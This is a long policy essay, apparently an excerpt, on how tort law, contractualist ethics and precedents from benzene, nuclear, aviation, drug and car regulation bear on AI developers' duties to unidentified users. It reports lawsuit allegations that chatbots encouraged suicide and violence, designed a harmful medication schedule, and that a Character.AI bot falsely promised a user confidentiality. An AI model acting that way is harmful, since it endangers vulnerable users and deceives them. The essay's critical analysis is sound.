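Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, judges a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full health and a one-in-1,000 chance of death, so about a thousand will die. A parent thinking only of their own child could well choose the second vaccine, and Frick argues that this makes choosing it justifiable to every child, including those who die.

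Reibetanz (1998), in *Contractualism and Aggregation*, argues that if we know somebody will die under a principle, that person's complaint has the full weight of a death, even if we can't identify them. In his 1998 book, Scanlon also rejects discounting a complaint because the harm was unlikely. For him, the odds instead affect how much precaution people can reasonably demand of one another. He later moved towards judging principles by people's prospects.

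The table shows what these views imply for the safeguard. It uses the official U.S. value of a life, $14.2 million, to compare risks with nuisances, although contractualists don't have to measure complaints in money.

| Basis of judgement | 50-cent nuisance, equal risk | $1 nuisance, equal risk | $1 nuisance, all risk borne by a million recognisable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs and benefits | Required | Not required | Not required |
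| Each person's prospects | Required | Not required | Required |
| Losses that will fall on someone | Required | Required | Required |

If all users face the same risk, the safeguard is worth 71 cents to each of them. Since its nuisance costs each user $1, they would all rather go without it, and on Frick's view it should not be required. If a million vulnerable users bear all the risk, the safeguard is worth $71 to each of them. Each gains $70 after subtracting the nuisance, far more than the $1 that anyone else loses, so their complaint justifies the safeguard even though its total cost of $100 million exceeds its total benefit of $71 million.

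The two contractualist views also have awkward results. In the last column, judging by prospects would require the safeguard as long as the nuisance was below $35.50 per person, a total of $3.55 billion to save five lives. Judging by actual losses seems to require every further safeguard that saves somebody while burdening each user only slightly, until the system is useless. Scanlon's remark about reasonable precautions suggests a way out, which is to judge the combined burden of all such safeguards instead of each one separately.

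All three approaches require the 50-cent safeguard, so a legislator who wants only cheap protections can accept premise 4 without choosing among the approaches. The choice matters for safeguards that most users would rather not have.

### Identified and statistical lives

People readily give money to save a particular sick child, but news that a tax cut will lead to a few more hospital deaths moves them much less. Schelling (1968) made this contrast famous in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. Many economists regard the difference as a bias, because a statistical victim dies just as surely as a named one.

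Frick's view partly justifies the preference. A trapped miner faces near-certain death, so his complaint is far stronger than that of anyone whose risk would fall by one in 20 million. The view therefore favours rescuing one miner over a safety measure that would save five unknown people. Frick accepts that other moral considerations can outweigh this one. The conflict also matters less for legislators than for rescuers, because legislators usually set priorities before anyone is trapped. At that stage, the policy that saves five gives everyone better prospects.

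More troublingly, a developer could owe less on this view by not finding out which users are vulnerable. If nobody can tell who the million vulnerable users are, every user's risk looks the same, and the $1 safeguard is no longer required. Once the developer identifies them, it owes them the safeguard, although the number of expected deaths hasn't changed. Any duty based on prospects therefore needs a further duty to investigate.

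Critics also object that Frick's approach would permit choosing people by lottery for lethal medical experiments, if the resulting cures improved everyone's chances. He replies that each stage of a policy must be justifiable when it happens, and the person about to undergo the experiment can object at that point. By the same reasoning, once a user tells a chatbot about a suicide plan, the developer can no longer defend a careless reply by saying that the average user's risk was one in ten million.

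### The prevention paradox

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a similar problem in public health, which he called the prevention paradox. A measure that brings large benefits to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. In *Strategy of Prevention* (1981), he estimated that if men changed their diet enough to lower their cholesterol by a tenth, about one in fifty would avoid a heart attack by 55. The other 49 would eat differently for decades and perhaps get nothing from it.

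The AI safeguard would inconvenience 20 million people for each death it prevented in a year. Hardly any of them would notice a benefit, and those whose lives it saved would never know. Users therefore have little reason to demand such a safeguard and may switch to a competitor that leaves it out. This supports premise 5, because commercial pressure could push developers away from a safeguard that is in everyone's interest.

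Rose pointed out in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk, so a developer who protects only high-risk users could miss most of the harm. Suppose a million vulnerable users account for five of the ten deaths, and the other 99 million users account for the other five. A vulnerable user's risk is then about 99 times anyone else's, but a safeguard that covers only vulnerable users can't prevent more than half the deaths. It would still be the better choice if the safeguard were a large nuisance, because it would spare 99 million people that nuisance.

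### Whom the law protects

Negligence law can protect people whom the defendant could not have identified in advance. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a case about a snail allegedly found in a bottle of ginger beer, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to the eventual consumer. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that a leading American restatement of tort law imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm.

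Courts are more reluctant to impose a duty when another person's crime causes the harm. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. He did so within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, partly because he had not threatened an identifiable victim.

A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. A population-level estimate could show that some of ChatGPT's users will plan violence, but not which ones. It is therefore much stronger grounds for a duty to train the model to refuse help with attacks than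 for a duty to warn about a particular attacker.

### The probability of causation

Even where a duty exists, a claimant must show that breaching it caused the injury. Suppose 1,000 users of a chatbot would die by suicide in a given period without it, and 1,200 do with it. The relative risk is 1.2, and there are 200 excess deaths. If the 1,200 families have no other evidence, each can show only about a 17 per cent chance that their relative's death was one of the 200. Civil courts require more than 50 per cent, so every claim fails and the developer pays no damages for the excess deaths.

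The formula for this share is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. It covers only cases among exposed people, unlike the attributable share of a whole population. The share exceeds 50 per cent when RR exceeds 2, which is why some courts ask whether an exposure doubled the risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US appeals court applied this rule to claims that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, and ruled against the families. The court accepted that a lower relative risk might be enough when combined with other evidence about the claimant.

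The more-likely-than-not rule is a poor deterrent because a developer's liability can jump from none to full once the relative risk passes 2. At a relative risk of 2.1, there would be 2,100 deaths, 1,100 of them excess. The chance that the developer caused any given death would be 52 per cent, so every family could win, and the developer would pay for 1,000 deaths it didn't cause.

Greenland and Robins (2000), in *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation*, raise a deeper objection. The 17 per cent figure is the share of deaths that are excess, but exposure may also have hastened the deaths of many people who would have died later in the same period. In the extreme case, the chatbot hastened all 1,200 deaths, and the statistics would still show an excess of only 200.

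Exposure can also harm some people and protect others. Suppose the chatbot prevents 500 of the original 1,000 deaths and causes 700 new ones. The total is still 1,200, but the chatbot caused 58 per cent of those deaths. This is realistic, since some users credit chatbots with stopping a suicide, while families blame them for other suicides. The 17 per cent figure is therefore a minimum for the average claimant, assuming the relative risk is accurate. Courts that treat it as the actual probability may reject claims that are more likely than not to be true.

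This doesn't help claimants much on its own, because a range from 17 to 100 per cent is too wide to count as proof. They need evidence about the individual.

### The suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

Lawsuits over chatbots supply this kind of evidence. Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaign group that represents claimants, describes its case over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The group alleges that the chatbot steered him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. It says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on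 which she reduced her anti-seizure medicine.

If a chat log contains a dangerous schedule and the patient followed it, a court can trace the cause without a relative risk. Less direct evidence can also be enough. Suppose a chatbot encouraged suicide in the logs of 120 of the 200 people whose deaths were excess (60 per cent), and of 50 of the other 1,000 (5 per cent). If a family had such a log, the chance that the death was an excess one would be 120 in 170, or 71 per cent. The other 80 excess deaths would still go uncompensated. A court would also have to guess at the two percentages, since it sees only the cases brought before it.

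Relying on individual evidence may favour the wrong cases for preventing harm. Habib's case is easier to argue because there was no past illness to serve as an obvious alternative explanation. If chatbots are most dangerous to people who are already ill, those people's families will have the hardest time in court.

The cases against OpenAI are at an early stage and could last for years. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve wrongful death suits (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits over suicide and other harm, and claimants' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily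 Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida, which sued in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can try to prove that a company misled the public without proving whose injury the product caused, so these suits may avoid the 17 per cent problem.

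Earlier in 2026, Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). One user, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, died in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of its characters. The settlements ended the cases before a verdict, so they left open whether the app caused the harm.

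None of these suits can show how common such deaths are, or whether chatbots cause more than they prevent. But even if chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause, that would be no defence against a claim. If a chatbot talks two people out of suicide and a third into it, the third person's family still has a grievance.

### Shavell's test applied to a bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its case offers a test of Shavell's points about hidden knowledge, dispersed harm and defendants who can't pay.

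State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI had marketed itself as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If this allegation is true, the company had information that families lacked, and a duty to publish safety data would have helped those families before anyone was hurt.

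Whether the harm was dispersed is harder to judge. The states put the number of monthly users at more than 20 million. The families who sued had suffered deaths or serious injuries and could point to conversations as evidence. A user who became a little lonelier would have neither the evidence nor enough at stake to hire a lawyer. The number of such users is unknown, so the filing doesn't show how much harm went uncompensated.

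The evidence on ability to pay is much clearer. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. The winning bid for the app includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. At $14.2 million per life, the combined total of about $45 million would cover only three deaths, even with no other creditors.

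Claimants may not be able to pursue the buyer either. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets free of all claims, to the fullest extent bankruptcy law allows. The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. A statutory duty of care would apply to whoever ran the app after the sale, whatever happened to old claims. But a fine for past breaches would be about as hard to collect as damages.

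The prospect of insolvency weakens deterrence even while a company is solvent. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets has a one per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. A safeguard that removed the risk would be worth $10 million a year to society. But the developer can lose only $50 million, so the safeguard would save it $500,000 a year in expected liability, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that.

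But the bankruptcy isn't good evidence that lawsuits destroyed the company. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company listed potential liabilities as one of several causes of the bankruptcy, but it would have been losing money without them. Its failure supports Shavell's point about defendants who can't pay, but is weak evidence about whether fear of lawsuits made it safer or less safe while it was in business.

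### The case for relying on liability

Defenders of liability can answer each of Shavell's points. Lawsuits can uncover hidden knowledge, because courts order companies to hand over internal documents. The states' notice, for example, cites Kentucky's earlier complaint for account figures from Character.AI's own records. Regulators may never ask for such records, or may become too close to the companies they supervise.

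Courts could use proportional liability to compensate for dispersed harm. If each of the 1,200 families received 17 per cent of full compensation, the developer would pay about as much as if it had fully compensated 200. This removes the all-or-nothing threshold for compensation and gives the developer the right total incentive, as long as the relative risk is accurate. But it underpays families whose relatives died because of the chatbot and compensates families whose relatives died from other causes. Researchers don't yet have a relative risk estimate for chatbots that is reliable enough to use.

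Legislators could address insolvency by requiring developers to carry insurance, and claimants can sue wealthier partners, as the early suits against Character.AI did by also naming Google. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. If an incident that did $1 million of harm had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster, the court could add $100 million in punitive damages. Developers would then have a reason to take care before a catastrophe, and could choose their own precautions.

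Other proposals aim to make fault easier to prove. Mukherjee and Chang suggest tracing an AI system's actions to the choices of its developer, deployer and user, and treating its safety architecture as a sign of how much care the developer took. This could help a court decide who was responsible for a known event, but it wouldn't show which 200 of 1,200 deaths were excess. Some legislators favour strict liability, under which claimants don't have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation.

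These replies show that lawsuits have some use. But proportional liability requires a relative risk, insurers need expected losses to set a premium, and Weil's punitive damages require a probability for a catastrophe that has never happened. Anyone who rejects regulation because population-level estimates are unreliable therefore can't rely on these remedies. Premise 5 holds for harms that can't be identified in individual cases and for losses that exceed a developer's assets. It is weaker for deaths where the chat log is clear and the defendant can pay damages, because courts may handle those cases reasonably well.

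### A duty to look for harm

Families and regulators can act on these harms only if somebody detects them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers are responsible for doing so. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has undertaken to act in another person's interest and has power over things that matter to that person. Lange thinks developers of AI assistants become fiduciaries when they design a system to seem attentive and supportive, and users come to rely on it over weeks or months.

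A fiduciary's duty of care includes finding out what competent judgement requires. Someone who becomes delusional over several months may not notice the change from one conversation to the next, while the developer can see the pattern across many users. Lange concludes that a developer who could detect such a pattern and doesn't look is in breach, whether or not it could have prevented the harm.

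This avoids much of the difficulty in premise 4. The developer owes the search to every user who relies on the system, so it doesn't have to know which of them will suffer. It also can't reduce its obligations by staying ignorant. However, because the argument depends on users relying on the system, it is most convincing for companion apps, weaker for occasional use, and doesn't cover strangers whom a user attacks. Lange offers it as a standard for how developers organise themselves, not as a basis for individual lawsuits, so a legislature would still have to turn it into law.

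He limits the duty to what is reasonable, but doesn't let developers decide what that is. Independent reviewers would examine any claim that monitoring was too difficult or expensive. They would have access to the developer's data and cost estimates, and the authority to publish what they found.

Monitoring conflicts with privacy, and Lange acknowledges that it gives developers more power over users. A developer could also choose a system that hides harmful patterns and cite privacy as the reason. Lange would allow this if the developer's real aim was to protect privacy, and forbid it if the aim was to avoid knowing about the patterns. This test is hard to enforce, because the same encryption could pass or fail depending on the motive, and a company can write its records with reviewers in mind. Lange leaves the wider conflict between care and privacy unresolved.

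The Character.AI case shows what can go wrong when a company stores conversations. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company later put users' chat histories up for sale with the app, and forty-two attorneys general objected. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that the histories will transfer with the app so that users can keep their accounts, and that the buyer will receive no data from the accounts of users under 18.

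Developers could estimate how many users are at risk without monitoring all of them. If 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning, a random sample of one million would contain about 1,500 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5 per cent, apart from errors by the detector. For a service with 800 million users, that means examining one user in 800. Detecting gradual decline would require following the same people for months, which developers could do with volunteers, though volunteers may differ from other users. Finding and helping each person in danger, however, would require scanning everyone's conversations. A law could require the sampling, set a date for deleting the data, and forbid its sale in a bankruptcy.

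## How other hazards turned risk estimates into duties

Long before AI, regulators imposed duties to protect people they couldn't identify, often based on poor risk estimates. They did this for workplace chemicals, nuclear power, aviation, medicines and cars, and each has a long enough record to judge how well the duties worked.

### Workplace chemicals

Benzene is an ingredient of petrol and is used to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut its limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Several studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia, but the evidence at or below 10 ppm was limited. A Dow Chemical study of 594 workers had found three leukaemia deaths at low exposures, where 0.2 would be expected at the normal death rate. Chance alone would produce three or more only about one time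 in 900. But all three workers had probably handled other possible carcinogens, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures.

OSHA did not estimate how many lives the lower limit would save. Under its policy for carcinogens, it assumed that no exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

The Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980, in the Benzene case. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that existing exposures more likely than not posed a "significant" risk. In his examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand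 chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal. Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion that contains these odds, and Stevens added that the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". Even so, one in a thousand became a working rule. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), the agency treats one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career as clearly significant.

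The period over which a regulator measures risk can change how serious it looks. An industry witness had testified that benzene at existing levels would kill at most two people every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require $266 million in capital spending and $34 million a year in running costs. On the witness's figures, the running costs alone would be about $100 million for each death prevented. Over a 45-year career, the same death rate amounts to at most 15 deaths, or a risk of one in 2,000 for each worker, which is half the risk in Stevens's second illustration.

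In the running example, each user's one-in-ten-million yearly risk of death adds up to about 4.5 in a million over 45 years, far below one in 1,000. OSHA has suggested that a risk approaching six in a million could also be significant. But with 100 million users, the AI system would kill 450 people over those 45 years, thirty times the witness's estimate for benzene. A legislature that copied the Benzene test for AI would need to decide whether the total number of deaths counts.

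*Benzene and leukemia* (1987) provided better data on benzene by comparing workers by cumulative exposure. Leukaemia deaths rose from about the normal rate in the least exposed group to 66 times that rate in the most exposed. There were few deaths, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but someone who spent 45 years at the old limit would have been in the most exposed group. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) restored the 1 ppm limit, along with duties to monitor the air and check workers' health. According to The Synergist (2016), OSHA still expected ten deaths per 1,000 workers at the 1 ppm limit, but did not set a lower one for reasons of feasibility.

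The delay probably caused deaths. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths. The industry witness's maximum rate would have meant three deaths over nine years, which is too low by a factor of at least ten if the later estimate is right. Requiring stronger evidence protected industry from a weakly supported rule, but workers bore the risk while researchers gathered that evidence.

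OSHA's next attempt, in 1989, lowered the limits for 212 substances and set new ones for 164 more. OSHA estimated that the package would prevent 683 deaths a year. A federal appeals court threw out the entire package in 1992, although the challengers had contested only 23 limits. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, the court held that a total for all the substances could not show a significant risk from any one of them. In 2014 OSHA had limits for about 470 substances, most of them unchanged since 1971, while industry estimated that 8,300 were in significant commercial use.

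The Benzene test worked tolerably when OSHA could spend years on one chemical, but badly when it had hundreds to deal with. It would work even less well for AI. If a regulator had to prove a significant risk separately for each harm from each new model, developers would often replace the model before the proof was ready.

Legislators can avoid this by reversing the burden of proof. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes required a company to prove its substance safe. He also said that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the legal limit, to check whether its assumptions were right. The equivalent for AI would be to require evaluations of systems that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous.

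### Nuclear power

Researchers could count deaths from benzene, but they had no such record for major reactor accidents. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to estimate the chance and consequences of one. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes his proposal to use fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, with failure rates taken from operating data. His 1975 study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

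The executive summary of Rasmussen's study claimed that reactor accidents were less likely than fires, plane crashes and natural disasters, and would do less harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over safety regulation, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that he had "greatly understated the uncertainty". The NRC withdrew its approval of the summary, though its statement (NRC, 1979) still supported wider use of the study's method.

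Two months after that statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) cites later analysis that found the study had correctly identified the type of risk behind the accident and that its health effects would probably not be serious. The fault trees had been useful for finding weak points even though nobody could vouch for the overall probability.

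After half a century of reactor operation, it is still unclear whether that probability was right. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts worldwide, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. With about 450 reactor-years of operation each year, that rate would mean a core melt about every four years, whereas Rasmussen's figure would mean one every 44 years. But the ten include accidents at early and experimental reactors, and the article argues that the present risk is much lower. America's commercial water-cooled reactors, the type Rasmussen studied, have had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At his rate, the expected number would be about 0.2, with roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one. The American record is compatible with his estimate, but also with a risk several times higher.

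The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of cancer death from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. At the accident rates of the time, the first goal allowed about five deaths per ten million people a year. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) notes that the goals were not a regulation but influenced later regulatory decisions. Because the goals limit the risk to an average neighbour, they don't become stricter when more people live nearby. They also leave out contaminated land and mass evacuation, which accounted for much of the harm at Fukushima in 2011.

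Britain's limits on individual risk, one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for the public, also come from nuclear power. HSE published them in 1988 after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, and later applied them to other industries. British nuclear inspectors have a separate target for accidents that would kill 100 or more people. The total chance of such an accident at a site should be below one in 100,000 a year, and preferably below one in ten million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Together, the limits and the target protect individuals and restrict societal risk, which the American goals address only indirectly.

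Operators make many of these estimates themselves, and the results can depend heavily on the analyst. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. One was originally estimated to be 13 times as likely to have an accident as the other, but only twice as likely after some recalculation. An AI regulator would have similar trouble comparing two developers' risk estimates unless both had to use the same assumptions.

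### Aircraft

Airliner rules in America and Europe require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this number from accident counts. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. New designs had to do no worse, so the total allowance for system failures was one in ten million per flight hour. Regulators assumed an aircraft might have a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each one in a billion.

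Flight tests cannot confirm a rate as low as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 67 years to fly that long. Manufacturers instead estimate the rate by combining the measured failure rates of parts in fault trees. To guard against errors in these estimates, the rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is.

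A limit per flight hour doesn't tighten as people fly more. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year, the total allowance would be ten crashes a year from system failures. Such crashes have been much rarer, so the rule has worked well overall.

The worst recent failure of aviation's safety rules was the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a mistaken activation as a familiar problem and correct it within seconds. It therefore classed such an event as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion target and the ban on single failures didn't apply. False readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

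The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Boeing also made the software considerably more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff who needed to know were unaware of the change. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It used this population-level estimate to justify a repair when it could have grounded the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came about three months later.

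Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that AI developers should not be the only judges of what is safe enough, just as food and drug manufacturers are not. The 737 MAX case supports this, but it also shows that an independent regulator isn't enough if it depends on the company to understand the product. An outsider has to be able to challenge assumptions about how people will behave. For example, an AI developer's low estimate of harm could depend entirely on the assumption that users will check dangerous advice or that parents will respond to an alert.

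### Medicines

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug companies to prove through controlled trials that a medicine works, as well as showing that it is safe. Such trials provide the causal evidence needed for premise 1.

But trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug harms each person with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks above one in 1,000. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in the trial, but would injure 1,000 people if ten million took the drug. A trial would need to follow 30 million people for a year to rule out the AI example's risk of one in ten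 million a year.

Drug regulators therefore continue to watch for harm after approval. Reports from doctors and patients are good at revealing unusual injuries, such as those from thalidomide, but poor at revealing increases in common ones. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack would have had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Individual cases of suicide and psychosis among chatbot users are similarly hard to attribute to the chatbot.

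Downing and colleagues (2017) examined 222 medicines that the US regulator approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, about a third, a new safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a prominent warning or a public safety notice. This shows that surveillance finds problems that trials miss, though critics could also call it a failure of testing before sale. Since 2007 the regulator has been able to order studies and new warnings after approval, and it can now search the health records of millions of patients instead of waiting for reports.

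### Cars and automated vehicles

Under a 1966 law, American car makers certify that a new model meets federal standards and can sell it without a regulator's approval, but the road safety regulator can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Since 1975 the government has also recorded every fatal crash on public roads.

US road deaths per 100 million miles driven fell by about three-quarters, from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Safer cars contributed, as did better roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws. Total deaths across the population fell by only about one-fifth, from about 51,000 to about 41,000, because Americans now drive much more.

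Automated cars can be compared with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers, whose crashes then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. This is another application of the 3/n rule. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. In a study by the robotaxi company Waymo, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than expected from human drivers in the same areas.

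Outsiders can check part of this, because since 2021 the regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. But this reporting duty needs enforcement. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise struck a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to the regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software.

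### What AI lacks

The older rules worked best where products stayed the same, someone could count exposure, the causes of harm were known, independent data existed, and people agreed on what counted as harm. AI meets most of these conditions less well, though how much less depends on the kind of harm.

| What helped | Older hazards | Chatbots and mental health | AI-assisted catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
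| Stable products | A drug keeps its formula for years | Developers change models often | Abilities also change when users add tools |
| Countable exposure | Flight hours, miles, doses | Developers can count users and messages | Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack |
| Known causes | Tested parts and randomised trials | Existing illness is hard to separate from the chatbot's effect | Better understood for cyber-attacks than for biology or loss of control |
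| Independent data | Crash investigations, health records | Developers hold most of the data | Outside tests exist, but very few relevant incidents |
| Agreed outcomes | Deaths, crashes | Clear for deaths, disputed for dependence | Clear for mass death, disputed for loss of control |

Some of these advantages existed only because governments created them. No national record of fatal car crashes existed until the government built one, and airliners carry flight recorders because the law requires them. A lack of independent data is therefore a weak reason to postpone regulating AI, since other industries came to have such data through reporting duties.

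Frequent product changes are a harder problem to fix. If a chatbot changes every few months, a year-long study may describe a version that nobody uses any more. A regulator could require developers to keep old versions available for testing and to record which version each user had. It could also require a new evaluation after large changes. These measures would help it attribute harm to a version, but a slow-developing harm might still appear only after several versions had contributed to it.

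### Which precedent fits which harm

Medicines and consumer products are the better precedents for widespread harm to users. Millions of people use the product, mostly to their benefit, and injuries may be impossible to detect without a comparison group. Trials can measure common effects such as loneliness, while surveillance is used to look for rare ones.

Full drug-style approval would be excessive for most chatbots, however, because someone who uses one to edit a letter isn't taking a treatment. A general assistant is closer to a car, which the maker can sell without prior approval but must monitor and repair. A product that claims to treat depression is closer to a medicine, and its developer could reasonably have to prove that claim before selling it. Recalls are easier for software, since a developer can update a chatbot for everyone within hours. An update can spread a dangerous mistake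 just as quickly, which is a reason to release large changes to a few users first.

Nuclear power is a better guide for rare catastrophes because regulators can't wait for enough accidents to study. They have to break a possible accident into steps, test the steps they can, and require several layers of protection in case the analysis is wrong. America's congressional auditors welcomed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of risk models but, as Longstreth and colleagues report, cautioned against making them the "sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions", advice that applies even more to AI.

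The comparison with reactors is limited because attackers look for ways around a safeguard, and reactor components don't. A safeguard that stopped 99 per cent of past attempts may stop far fewer once attackers learn how it works. An operator can also shut down a reactor, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't retrieve every copy. These differences make AI estimates less reliable than Rasmussen's, but they also strengthen the case for testing before release, since correcting a mistake later may be impossible.

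### Whether such rules suppress useful technology

Nuclear power is also the standard example used against this kind of regulation. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the average wait for an American construction licence rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor went from construction permit to operating licence in six years, and the second in thirteen. American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, says that only two reactors became operational in nearly 40 years under the licensing process introduced in 1989.

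Blocking a safe technology can kill people too. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels, so every unnecessary delay to a reactor may have led to deaths. These victims are statistical, and are as hard to identify as those of a reactor accident. The same objection applies to drug approval, because patients can die while waiting for a drug that would have saved them.

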